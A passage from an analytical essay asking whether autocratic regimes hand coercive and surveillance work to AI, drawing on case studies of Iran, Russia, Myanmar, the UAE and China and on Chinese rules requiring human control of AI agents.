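The cameras may have spared the police some confrontations, but the state also recruited civilians, through Nazer, to do work that only officers had done before. The technology did not restore obedience. Anastasopoulos and Lian say women were still defying the rules before the January 2026 uprising. Later that year, when Iran was at war and wanted to display national unity, state media sometimes highlighted women at pro-government rallies who were not fully observing the dress code, according to Reuters' *Iran's supreme leader urges Guards-linked Basij volunteers to broaden social reach*.

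### The uprising of January 2026

Protests over Iran's economic collapse began on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. Some participants received text messages telling them that the authorities had recorded their presence at "illegal gatherings", according to CircleID's *Iran Expands Digital Dragnet After Crushing Protests*. Such warnings should deter people if surveillance can replace force, but the protests continued to grow.

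On 8 January the government shut down the internet and mobile communications, and its forces began killing protesters on a large scale. A UN fact-finding mission verified videos of armed personnel firing towards crowds from rooftops, according to a summary in the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026). The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that security forces in Karaj used tear gas to trap demonstrators in narrow alleys before opening fire. Neither account mentions software that chose targets or machines that fired by themselves, so the killing falls outside all four levels of delegation.

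The number of dead is still uncertain. The government's figure is 3,117. Iran Human Rights has identified more than 4,200 victims and calls this a minimum, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران*. The group also found 27 people on official provincial lists who were missing from the list published by the president's office, so the government's total is incomplete even by its own records. The UN mission could not establish a death toll but believes it is significantly higher than the government's figure. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000. That is possible, because the shutdown and pressure on families hid many deaths, but it is far more than anyone has confirmed by name. Amnesty International says only that the forces killed thousands in less than 48 hours, according to The New Arab's *Iran-US tensions climb amid tanker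 attacks, blast on Qeshm*.

The timing of the deaths matters more here than the total. Iran Human Rights dates 3,356 of them, or 91 per cent of those it could date, to 8 and 9 January, and it recorded killings in 30 provinces. Local Stasi offices in East Germany ignored an order to make arrests in 1989, but men across Iran were willing to shoot on the same two days, so the Iranian leadership had little immediate need for machines that could not refuse orders. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention the use of foreign Shia militias, which suggests that the leadership may still have doubted some units.

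The shutdown also shows how little the regime relied on digital surveillance when the crisis was at its worst. The shutdown cut protesters off from one another, but it also stopped much of the online activity the state would normally watch.

### The hunt for protesters

AI became more useful after the protests subsided. CircleID reports that as the authorities gradually restored parts of the internet, they compiled lists of suspected protesters from phone locations, facial recognition and intercepted online activity. They also disabled some people's SIM cards and disrupted their banking.

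Le Monde and Forbidden Stories, a group of investigative journalists, found that the Iranian state had used intermediary companies to buy FindFace, a facial recognition program made by the Russian firm NtechLab. According to the surveillance researcher Nima Fatemi in Mediafax's *Recunoaștere facială rusească*, the police once had to send all their forces into the street to deal with a protest, but now they can record it, identify people from the videos and arrest them later, when they have enough interrogators. Officers still make each arrest, so this use of the software is level 1.

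Much of the hunt for protesters needed no AI. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes checkpoints across cities, where armed agents stopped cars and searched passengers' phones. Security forces also looked for wounded protesters in hospitals. In *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), a woman told Reuters that intelligence officers had threatened to arrest her mother in Iran over posts she had made from Istanbul. Anyone could read the posts, and the threat worked because officers could visit the family home.

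Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities had referred 10,538 people for prosecution by 17 February. In September, the police chief put the number of arrests at 6,000, according to Anadolu Agency's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026), but this probably leaves out arrests by other agencies. It is not known how many of these people were identified by software, so nobody can say whether AI made the campaign much larger or only somewhat quicker.

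The regime seems to have tolerated mistakes. CircleID mentions wrong identifications, and the experts in Mediafax's report doubt that the authorities care whether the system is faulty. The regime had just frightened most people off the streets, so it may have worried less that wrongful arrests would set off new protests. This gives some support to the idea that insecurity makes a ruler accept flawed AI. However, the regime was just as careless without AI. Its courts sentenced people to death after rapid trials, and by November it had executed at least 39 people in connection with the protests, some only weeks after their arrest.

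The danger to the regime then grew on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in their opening strikes. His son Mojtaba succeeded him and has stayed out of public view. If insecurity pushed rulers to hand coercion to machines, Iran in 2026 would be a likely place to see it.

Instead, the new leadership has tried to recruit more people. In August it brought back a cleric associated with the 2009 crackdown to lead the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Revolutionary Guards (Euronews, *Tehran brings back cleric behind 2009 crackdown to lead Basij militia*, 2026). In November Mojtaba Khamenei urged the militia to make "every Iranian, a Basiji". Amnesty describes pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns patrolling the streets.

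The leadership is also adopting AI, but in a way that depends on the Basij militia. On 23 November it launched a tool that maps neighbourhood resources and influential local people through mosques and the Basij. President Masoud Pezeshkian presents the wider scheme as a way to deliver healthcare, education and other help (AhlulBayt News Agency, *Pres. Pezeshkian*). *Iran’s new AI surveillance network raises fears of crackdown* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) cites experts who fear that the scheme will become a neighbourhood intelligence network. Their fear is reasonable, because the militia's head, Hossein Taeb, called for stronger neighbourhood intelligence the day before he announced the tool (HeadTopics, *Iran : Le Bassidj et l'IA au service de la surveillance de quartier*). But nobody has yet shown that the Basij uses the tool to find opponents. Even if it does, its members would gather the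 information and act on it, and the software would organise it.

Iran's crises seem to have changed what the government used AI for more than how much authority it gave AI. Its controlled national network dates from about 2013, long before either uprising. Fear gave the government reasons to search for uncovered women and then for protesters. Limited skills and equipment help explain why it searched for them using number plates and SIM cards, and why it bought software from Russia.

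### Moscow's cameras and the Wagner mutiny

Russia built much of its surveillance system before it faced an emergency. Moscow has been collecting detailed data on its residents since 2014, according to a book by the journalist Andrei Zakharov that Global Voices cites. The facial recognition software FindFace had its first major use in Russia at the 2018 football World Cup, and any government might want such software for a large sporting event. Police and security services in many regions adopted it afterwards.

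The authorities later turned the system on their opponents. After a protest in 2021, police used video to find Yevgeny Yesenov and arrested him at his flat the next day. A court sentenced him to four years in a penal colony. By 2023 Moscow had connected more than 220,000 video devices to a single storage and processing centre. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, police used the cameras to trace people who had painted anti-war graffiti or set fire to military enlistment offices. In each case the software identified a suspect and people did everything else.

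None of this helped much on 24 June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries seized a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, opened a criminal case against Prigozhin and called on his fighters to detain him, but they did not. Road crews dug up parts of the motorway and soldiers set up positions near the capital. Wagner shot down several military aircraft, but few units on the ground tried to stop it. The column turned back about 200 kilometres from Moscow after the president of Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko, negotiated a deal.

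Cameras could do little to stop the armed Wagner column, since everyone already knew who the mutineers were and where they were going. Putin lacked enough nearby forces that were both able and willing to fight them. Obedient machines are supposed to fix that weakness, so the mutiny should have made him keener to replace people with them than any street protest had.

Putin's publicly known response was counterbalancing, a more conventional measure than automation. Three days after the mutiny ended, Viktor Zolotov, a former bodyguard of Putin's who commands the National Guard, said that his force would receive tanks and other heavy weapons. Putin may also have bought software to monitor his officers, which he would have had good reason to keep secret, but he could hardly have hidden the replacement of a large guard force with machines.

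Three years later, the Investigative Committee still described its AI tools as a means of detection. In July 2026 its head, Bastrykin, praised software that searches for people suspected of "extremist" and "terrorist" activity. This use is level 1, or level 2 if the software also advises investigators whom to pursue.

Progress elsewhere has been slow. The Insider reports that by May 2026 only about 7 per cent of Russia's 15 million cameras, roughly a million, were connected to AI. The government plans to join the country's cameras in one national platform for an estimated 2 billion roubles (about $24 million). That is less than two dollars per camera, a small sum for a state that can pay for a major war.

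The FSB's attempt to automate political policing failed. One of its departments ordered a system called Pauk, or "spider", to collect news reports, combine them with the FSB's files, pick out activists and forecast protests. The contractor, a Kazan company that owed large state contracts to its ties with former senior officials, could not make the system work. Duty officers still write the daily summaries using older collection tools.

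Pauk suggests that the FSB was willing to use AI at level 2 but could not get a working product. Sanctions make chips expensive, and favouritism gave the job to a firm that could not do it, even though Russia had made an effort to keep its IT workers out of the army. Because the FSB had tried to buy an AI system, its continued use of officers does not show that it distrusted the technology.

### Myanmar's junta at war

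Myanmar's generals seized power on 1 February 2021, and soldiers and police shot protesters in the following weeks. A civil war followed, and the junta lost control of large areas. Outsiders know much less about Myanmar's security technology than about Iran's or Russia's.

The elected government that the generals overthrew had already begun to install Chinese-made cameras with facial recognition in the capital, Naypyidaw. In July 2022, people with direct knowledge of the projects told journalists that local authorities under the junta had started new camera schemes in at least five more cities. The coup may well have sped up these purchases, but the plans had begun under civilians, so some of the cameras might have gone up anyway.

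Here too the equipment is level 1, and it is useful only where the junta still governs. Cameras can help police arrest resistance members in cities the junta controls, but the junta has used soldiers, artillery and aircraft to recapture towns.

Myanmar is also the case where rulers have the most reason to distrust their own men, since thousands of soldiers and police have deserted or defected since the coup. Yet after heavy defeats in late 2023, the junta began enforcing a conscription law in February 2024 and announced no plan to replace soldiers with machines. Conscription is a poor remedy for disloyalty, because people forced into an army have even less reason to fight for it. The junta presumably chose it because it could round up young men quickly and had no machines that could hold a town.

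A lack of money probably limits the junta less than it once did, at least for detection, because of the falling costs that Feldstein and Joshi describe. A cheaper model can help a poor government search phone records, but the government still needs troops to fight a civil war.

### Delegating during a crisis and after it

A ruler has very little time to adopt a new system in an emergency. Iran's leaders had twelve days between the first protests and the second day of mass killing, and Putin had about one day. Neither could have bought, tested and installed an unfamiliar system in that time. In such a crisis, a ruler can realistically change only how much authority his existing systems have, for instance by letting them order arrests without human review. None of these three governments is publicly known to have done this, although Iran's shutdown would have made it hard to detect.

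A regime that survives a crisis has time to search its recordings for people who opposed it, and can then use AI to do so. Belarus did this after the mass protests of 2020, according to The Insider. Its security services ran facial recognition over archived video and photographs, and sent people to prison years after they had marched. This delayed use of recordings could help explain why governments buy more surveillance AI around periods of unrest without cutting back on soldiers. They would be buying the software to punish the last uprising or detect the next one early, and keeping the soldiers in case detection fails.

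How far each regime has gone fits its money, skills and access to suppliers better than it fits its insecurity. Myanmar's junta has probably been in the greatest danger for the longest time, yet it appears to have the least advanced technology. Russia has faced a shorter threat at home and has built more. But three countries are too few to separate these causes, and fear may still have made each government adopt more than it would have in quieter years.

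These cases may also understate how much rulers who distrust their forces would like to replace them. When soldiers and police refuse to act in a crisis, the ruler often falls before he can buy replacements. The rulers who survive tend to be those whose forces obeyed, as Iran's did, so they have less reason to want substitutes. Putin is a rare exception, because many of his forces stood aside in 2023 and he stayed in power. He gave tanks to men he trusted, but no supplier could have sold him a machine to do their work then.

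## Do personalist rulers delegate more than institutionalised regimes?

After the Wagner mutiny, Putin could promise tanks to the National Guard without first persuading a politburo or a junta. A personalist ruler is just as free to hand security work to AI, whereas the leader of an institutionalised autocracy has to win over his colleagues. But a personalist ruler often already has relatives and private guards to protect him, and few people who would dare tell him that a system doesn't work.

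### Vetoes, weak agencies and worse fates

Suppose a risky system needs approval from five senior figures, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of blocking it. It is approved about a third of the time. If it needs approval from only one equally cautious ruler, it is approved 80 per cent of the time. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) make a similar point in *From Democracies to Autocracies* about AI systems under central executive control, which fewer institutions can veto or constrain.

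However, a personalist ruler who distrusts computers can also keep them out on his own, even if all his security chiefs want them. Because nobody moderates his enthusiasm or suspicion, personalist regimes might differ more from one another than party-based regimes do, without delegating more on average.

The agencies that would lose work to AI are another obstacle. In a party-based or military regime, the interior minister or army commander may sit on the country's governing body and can use that position to protect jobs. A personalist ruler has often split or purged his agencies, so they find it harder to resist together. But these divisions scatter the records an AI system would search, which might make AI less useful to him even if it is easier to impose.

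Personalist rulers also have more to lose. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of them faced exile, prison or death after their fall, compared with 37 per cent of dominant-party leaders. This seems to imply that personalist rulers will accept more dangerous systems. We can check this by applying these percentages to the two threatened rulers in the earlier model, one who fears mass protest and one who fears a palace coup.

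| Effect of delegating, in percentage points per year | Risk of losing power | Risk of exile, prison or death, if personalist | The same, if dominant-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears the street | −1.6 | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Fears the palace | +3.2 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

The worse fate a personalist ruler faces if he loses power nearly doubles both the benefit of a good system and the harm from a bad one, so it doesn't change which ruler should delegate. It affects only how he should weigh drawbacks that wouldn't bring him down. He should be willing to spend more on a system that protects him, and to tolerate more wrongful arrests as long as they don't start an uprising.

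### Frightened advisers

Advisers in a personalist regime have good reason to keep quiet about faults, since the ruler can jail them and no party or army will protect them. Whether their silence leads to more delegation depends on how well the ruler understands the reason for it.

Suppose half of the AI systems on offer have a serious fault. In an institutionalised regime, advisers tell the leader about 90 per cent of the faulty systems. In a personalist regime, they tell him about only 20 per cent. Nobody complains about a sound system. If the leader hears no complaint, the probability that the system is faulty is

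- institutionalised regime: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9 per cent
- personalist regime: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 44 per cent.

A personalist ruler who knows how frightened his advisers are will learn almost nothing from their silence, and may well refuse the system. If he mistakes their silence for approval, he will think the risk is 9 per cent and go ahead. So fear among advisers makes delegation more likely only when the ruler underestimates that fear. Many rulers probably do, because advisers who are afraid to report a fault are also afraid to admit their fear to him.

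An institutionalised regime can reduce the problem by having one department check another's system and rewarding the checkers for finding faults. A personalist ruler could do the same, but he would have to let the checkers embarrass people close to him.

### Relatives, guards and weak armies

Personalist rulers may also lack the staff to run such systems. Democracy Digest's *The new dictators* summarises an article in which Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright argue that these rulers tend to dismantle institutions and sideline competent people because they fear for their own power. The same loyalty-competence trade-off makes skilled engineers scarce in the regimes where a ruler might most want machines to replace incompetent subordinates.

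But a shortage of skill may not stop a personalist ruler from buying AI. In their chapter of Ogden and Hagen's *Digital Repression* (2023), Frantz and Kendall-Taylor write that effective surveillance once required a ruler to recruit, train and arm thousands of loyal people. He can now import the tools and train a small group to use them. They also report that richer dictatorships have more digital capacity than poorer ones but don't rely more on digital repression. Poor regimes can use crude methods, such as shutting down the internet, which take little skill and no AI. A lack of skilled people may therefore limit how far a personalist ruler can move up the levels of delegation more than it limits how much he represses.

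A personalist ruler may have less need for AI guards, because he already has human guards whose fortunes depend on his. Saddam Hussein, for example, put his son Qusay in charge of the agency that protected him. A son can betray his father, but he has more to lose from a coup than most officers do. A party leader is less free to give the palace guard to his family, so AI might improve his protection more. But the leader's colleagues may prefer guards who answer to the party, and they would have reason to block any AI system that he alone controlled.

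In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied how fear of coups affects armies by comparing the wartime forces of North and South Vietnam and of Iran and Iraq. Where rulers worried most about coups, they promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training, centralised command and discouraged officers from sharing information, and armies run this way fought badly.

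Talmadge's book isn't about AI, but its findings apply to AI in two conflicting ways. A ruler who insists on making small military decisions himself might welcome software that lets him direct distant units from the palace. But such software needs accurate reports from those units and realistic exercises to test it, and he has restricted both because they would also help plotters.

Her Iraqi case also suggests that a ruler's willingness to delegate can change while his regime stays equally personalist. After defeats by Iran in 1986, Saddam let the Republican Guard train properly and gave its commanders more freedom, and in 1988 it helped recapture the Faw peninsula. His colleagues were as unable to constrain him in 1988 as in 1980, but the danger from Iran had grown. He gave this freedom to people he had chosen for their loyalty, though, and might not have given it to a machine built by strangers.

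### Repression across autocracies

No known study measures how much authority different types of autocracy give to AI. The closest evidence is on repression in general and on digital repression, much of which does not require AI.

*Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) uses data on degrees of personalism rather than regime types, and finds that repression increases as a ruler concentrates power in his own hands. A personalist ruler should therefore have more coercive work to delegate, but he could give it all to people rather than AI. Heavier repression might also make his software less accurate, as Yang found for censorship.

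Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright's *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020) compares dictatorships between 2001 and 2017. It uses an index built from experts' ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and creating state-controlled social media. The highest-scoring countries have different types of regime. They include party-ruled China, the Saudi and Emirati monarchies, and Turkmenistan, where one man dominated the state.

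The study found that a one-unit rise in the digital repression index, slightly more than one standard deviation, reduced the chance of any protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 per cent. But when a dictatorship increased its digital repression, torture and political killings also increased. Frantz and colleagues suggest that surveillance helps the authorities find the people they want to harm. The ratings depend on experts' judgement, and a threatened government may increase every kind of repression at once. Still, if digital tools had mainly replaced violent men, one would expect torture and killings to have fallen.

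The evidence that digital repression keeps regimes in power is weaker. Across countries, a digital repression score one unit higher went with a chance of collapse in a given year that was 1.3 percentage points lower; the average chance was 3.7 per cent. The result was not statistically significant when the researchers used other standard methods, and they found almost no effect when they compared each regime with itself over time. They controlled for whether an army officer or an established party led the regime, but did not test which kind of leader used more digital repression.

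The same study shows that the main danger to autocracies has shifted, which could matter more for delegation than the type of regime:

| How autocratic regimes fell | 1946–2000 | 2001–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Coups | About 33% | About 9% |
| Protests | 16% | 23% |

In the earlier model, a ruler who fears a mass uprising has more reason to delegate than one who fears removal by elites, so this shift should make AI more attractive to autocrats of every type. But the figures count only cases where a whole regime fell. Elites in the army and government have historically removed most dictators, and mass uprisings occur in less than 4 per cent of years under autocratic rule, according to Chin, Song and Wright in *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*. A party leader may therefore still fear removal by elites even when a coup is unlikely to bring down his regime.

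### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues come closest to comparing AI systems across regimes. They traced six systems through ten stages, from the first idea to current use, and looked for features that make authoritarian practices easier, such as links between police and welfare records. They expected these features to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies.

| System | Where | What it does | What became of it |
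|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads number plates | Still expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Identify suspects | Still expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Looks for welfare fraud | City officials dismantled it after bias audits |
| Lavender | Israel and Gaza | Identifies people as military targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Flags people for the police | Still expanding |
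| Sfera | Moscow | Takes metro payments by face and finds wanted people | Still expanding |

They found no clear pattern by type of regime. The systems in China and Russia were the most centralised, but Flock Safety's looser network also escaped oversight because no single body was responsible for it.

Israel's Lavender targeting system shows why a regime's type can be a poor guide to how much it delegates. Israel's army said that analysts checked whether each target met its legal criteria. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was male. If so, the system was officially at level 2 but close to level 3 in practice, in a country that the study's sources class as a democracy. The Xinjiang platform draws on advanced cameras, but simple rules determine whom the police detain.

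The study cannot show whether personalist rulers delegate more than party-based regimes, because China and Russia are its only autocracies. Its systems also do very different jobs, and a welfare office and an army at war would probably use AI differently under any government. In *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (2026), Tim Bernard notes that the sample is too small to generalise from. He still sees some difference between regimes in its results: the Chinese and Russian systems helped the authorities act against people pre-emptively, while the American and Israeli ones had formal safeguards that had little effect in practice.

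The last column of the table shows that the only system officials are known to have formally dismantled was in a democracy, where auditors had published its faults. This is a single case, and two other democracies are expanding their own systems. But it fits the idea that institutions affect whether a government can abandon a bad system more than whether it adopts one.

The study also contains a little evidence about insecurity. A security crisis preceded the Xinjiang platform, Flock Safety's network and Lavender, so a crisis may encourage governments of any type to adopt such systems. But the study has no comparison group of crises that led to no new system, so it is hard to know how much these crises mattered.

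### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious plans for AI in government, although its rulers have little obvious need of AI to stay in power. The ruling families have governed since the federation began in 1971, and no uprising or army faction visibly threatens them. Their plan suggests that insecurity is not the only reason rulers want to automate the state.

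The prime minister, Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced the plan to move half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years in April 2026. The official statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". It doesn't mention the police, the armed forces or the intelligence services.

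Later documents suggest that security is not among the first areas to change. The first phase covers services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. But the framework also requires every ministry to set up a team under its minister to carry out the plan, with no exception for the Interior Ministry, which is responsible for the police. The first four agents handle procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*). The government says they mostly help officials and do not replace them.

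The government has also ruled out AI for some work for now. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, said that about 70 per cent of services could tolerate some use of AI, but that a mistake in the other 30 per cent would be too serious, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services*. The report doesn't list the services in either group, though arrests and the protection of the ruling families would plausibly fall in the 30 per cent. Every federal agent must also connect to a "control tower", which logs its actions so that people and other AI systems can audit them, as a government worried about losing control would want.

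The police are nevertheless preparing to use more AI. WAM's *Dubai Police advances Agentic AI plans* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Dubai Police discussed expanding agentic AI in policing and administration, and cited the national target. The force belongs to the emirate, not the federal government, so the target appears to be spreading beyond the federal ministries it first applied to. At an Interior Ministry forum with Presight, a company in the Emirati technology group G42, exhibitors showed an assistant for investigators and systems for digital evidence and for command and control. The newspaper Al-Ittihad describes these as ways to support people's decisions.

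Senior security officials have been more cautious than the prime minister. At a November conference on AI agents in government and security operations, the Interior Ministry's undersecretary, Khalifa Hareb Al Khaili, called for "preserving the human role in decision-making" (WAM's *Ministry of Interior organises conference on Agentic AI, zero bureaucracy* (2026)). Such a statement is easy to make, and the ministry could change its mind, but it is consistent with the tools on display, which belong to level 1 or 2. The Emirates has publicly promised decision-making machines for its civil service but not for its security forces.

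The plan is therefore good evidence that a ruler does not have to be insecure to want to automate the state. The government says it wants lower costs, higher productivity and faster services, which is plausible for a country rich enough to invest in technology. The plan is much weaker evidence about coercion. A secure government has little reason to take risks with its police, so both sides of the argument would predict its caution there.

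The Emirates is also hard to classify as personalist or institutionalised. Its ruling families make it an institutionalised autocracy by the usual definition, but the plan began as a directive from the president, Mohamed bin Zayed, and the cabinet approved a framework for it the following month. Few people seem to have had the chance to veto it. The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopt AI, which gives them a reason to hide their systems' faults. The control tower could expose those faults if its auditors are free to report them.

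The Presidential Court, the president's own office, aims to go further than the federal target and move 75 per cent of its services to agentic AI within two years, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. These are office services, and the announcement does not cover who will guard the president. He hired his foreign battalion in 2011, when he was crown prince of Abu Dhabi and machines were not an option, and he has not said whether he would choose differently now.

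## Has China's party-based regime held back?

China is the most important test of whether party-based regimes are more cautious about AI. The Communist Party has ruled since 1949, and its committees and ministries give senior officials ways to stop a risky system. Yet China also provides the best evidence that unrest speeds up adoption, since its police bought more facial recognition after protests. The regime could be both cautious and quick to adopt if it buys a lot of AI but lets it decide very little. The question is therefore which decisions China has kept in human hands, and whether it did so out of caution.

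### The Zero Trust system

The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed Zero Trust with the party's internal discipline bodies to catch corrupt officials. Stephen Chen described the system in the South China Morning Post in February 2019 (*Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*). It could search more than 150 protected databases in central and local government and map an official's family and friends. If an official's savings jumped, or a relative bid for a government contract, the system estimated the chance that this was corrupt and alerted the authorities when the estimate passed a set level. It could also use satellite images to check whether an official had pocketed the money for a village road.

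Since 2012 the system had caught 8,721 government employees. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. A discipline official in Ningxiang, in Hunan province, said that his agency verified the results and that humans always made the final decision, which puts the system at level 2. One of the researchers said it was usually right but bad at explaining its conclusions, so a person had to work closely with it.

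The developers tried it in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 per cent of China's administrative area. These places were relatively poor and far from the centres of power. Another researcher said the aim was to "avoid triggering large-scale resistance among bureaucrats", especially the most powerful ones.

Officials still resisted the system. By early 2019, Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan, had switched it off. It was still running in Xiushui, in Jiangxi province, where a discipline official said that nobody in government handed over data willingly, but that they usually gave in to a little pressure. Some officials also questioned the system's access to sensitive databases, because no law or regulation authorised a computer to search them. The researchers saw little or no hope of a national version.

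The figures don't show that Zero Trust was too efficient, which the article's headline raises as a possible reason that officials turned it off. The system covered about 1 per cent of the country and accounted for about 0.6 per cent of the estimated 1.4 million members and government employees the party had disciplined since 2012. This comparison is crude, because poor counties may have fewer officials than average and human inspectors were working there too, but it gives no sign that the software caught far more people than ordinary investigators did.

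Much of the account also comes from anonymous researchers, who would probably rather blame frightened officials than faults in their own system. The governments that dropped the system did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Cost or poor results may have contributed to their decisions.

### Who can refuse to be watched?

Even so, Zero Trust met much more opposition within the government than the police's cameras seem to have. Officials had an obvious reason to stop a system that looked into their own bank accounts, but none to stop cameras that watched the public and made their work easier. An institutionalised elite can therefore block AI that monitors its own members and still accept its use on everyone else.

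But local officials switched Zero Trust off, not the senior colleagues who might restrain a leader. This fits the agency problem, since subordinates refused to let their superiors see what they were doing. The choice of poor counties for the trial is better evidence of elite power. No minister had to veto the system, because its developers expected trouble and kept it away from powerful people.

Rank-and-file police had less protection from monitoring. The South China Morning Post also mentions a cloud system in Guizhou province that tracked every police officer's movements and gave live reports on them. A constable can't easily switch off a system his commander wants, but a county government can stop cooperating with one that embarrasses its leaders. A ruler might therefore find it easier to monitor patrol officers than to monitor the officials who could organise against him.

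The resistance seems mainly to have delayed the monitoring of officials rather than ended it. At a meeting in January 2026, the party's anti-corruption body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, called for a digital supervision system. At the same meeting, Xi Jinping asked for new oversight methods that would detect corruption promptly, according to *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026).

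China already uses some AI tools to detect corruption. In Zhejiang province, AI that checks public tenders flagged several projects, and inspectors detained Feng Jiang, a state-assets administrator, in January 2025. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of the committees reviewing their bids, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026), attributes several verified cases to the system's alerts. In the north-eastern city of Suihua, inspectors used the DeepSeek language model to find three dead people still receiving old-age subsidies, according to RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), by Stefanie Kam.

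These tools are narrower than Zero Trust because they check particular flows of public money rather than an official's whole private life. In 2026 Liu Yi, a Beijing academic whom Yang quotes, was still urging the authorities to build platforms that combine departments' data on money, company ownership and family ties. Zero Trust had done much the same in 30 places seven years earlier, but Liu's appeal suggests that a national system of this kind is probably not yet in general use.

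### Official rules on human control

Two national texts from 2025 and 2026 come closest to setting limits on AI in domestic security. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the earlier one, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), with the national planning agency. The guidelines cover government departments in general and contain no separate rules for the police.

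The agencies give large models a "supportive" role. In law enforcement, a model may record case data, look for clues, find similar precedents and recommend how to handle a case. Departments may also use AI to search footage from drones and cameras for abnormal behaviour, or to recommend responses to public safety emergencies. These uses all belong to levels 1 and 2.

But the guidelines do not require a person to check every result. Departments must take reasonable measures against errors, and the agencies suggest several, including manual review, real-time controls on a model's output, and having models check one another. The agencies also encourage departments to experiment with AI agents and "embodied AI", which includes robots. They offer the guidelines as a basic reference, which leaves departments considerable discretion.

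Other provisions affect the risk of capture. Counties should in principle use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. Fewer models are easier for the centre to supervise, but a hidden loyalty in a provincial model would reach every county that used it. The agencies say they want models to be shared mainly to avoid waste and the security risks of a fragmented system, so this rule is weak evidence that they fear capture. Departments must also log how they use AI and audit the logs. The agencies suggest that companies could build and operate the systems while departments pay for what they use, which would make the state more dependent on outside engineers.

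The newer text, *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* (2026), covers AI agents and lists 33 kinds of use, including public safety. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the same two agencies and the industry ministry issued it on 8 May 2026. In the translation by the newsletter Sinocism, the agencies call for tools to detect and block agents' "non-compliant" behaviour and to recover from it. They are clearly concerned about loss of control, though not only in security work.

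AI agents in China must not exceed their authorisation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that users must also keep the final power to decide, and that high-risk fields such as public safety will face mandatory standards, registration with the government and product recalls. The same plan aims for 70 per cent adoption in major industries by 2027, so the government also wants agents to spread quickly.

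In policing, "final power to decide" could mean that an officer must approve each arrest before it happens, which would keep the police at level 2. It could also mean only that an officer can cancel an order the system has already sent, which would put them at level 3. The mandatory standards for public security could settle which meaning applies, but in May the agencies had only promised to support writing them. Either way, the rules protect the control of the user, which is the police force and not the person it arrests.

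In July a national standards committee added security guidelines for organisations that deploy agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, has focused more on systems run by others than on its own. MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026) reports that the ministry's new rules expand police inspections of data processing and algorithms in cyberspace. The ministry does not appear to have published similar limits on the police's own AI.

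The most direct warning about handing over authority comes from a May 2026 guide to AI agents in the justice system by the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and its research partners. They insist that agents should only assist, and warn that courts' core powers could be "hollowed out" if they pass improperly to machines. They would let agents deliver documents, enter data and answer simple queries. But the guide is for courts and their software developers, so it does not restrain the police.

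Other official bodies describe agents in bolder terms. In a December 2025 report on government agents, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Peking University define them as systems that can perceive their surroundings, decide independently and carry out tasks. They see such agents moving from trials to large-scale use. This definition can still fit the "supportive" role, since an agent that decides which office should receive a complaint has no power over anyone's freedom. But it could also encourage a police force that wanted to give agents more than a supportive role.

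### Does practice follow the rules?

Chinese police and courts use AI widely, mostly to assist people. The Kunpeng AI Police Team uses hundreds of models to help detect fraud, prevent crime and investigate cases, according to the University of Oxford's *China AI Justice Atlas*. The Supreme People's Court planned for every court to use AI tools by the end of 2025, and for AI to be fully part of the judicial process by 2030. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) describes prosecutors' software that can suggest whether to detain a suspect and predict the likely sentence.

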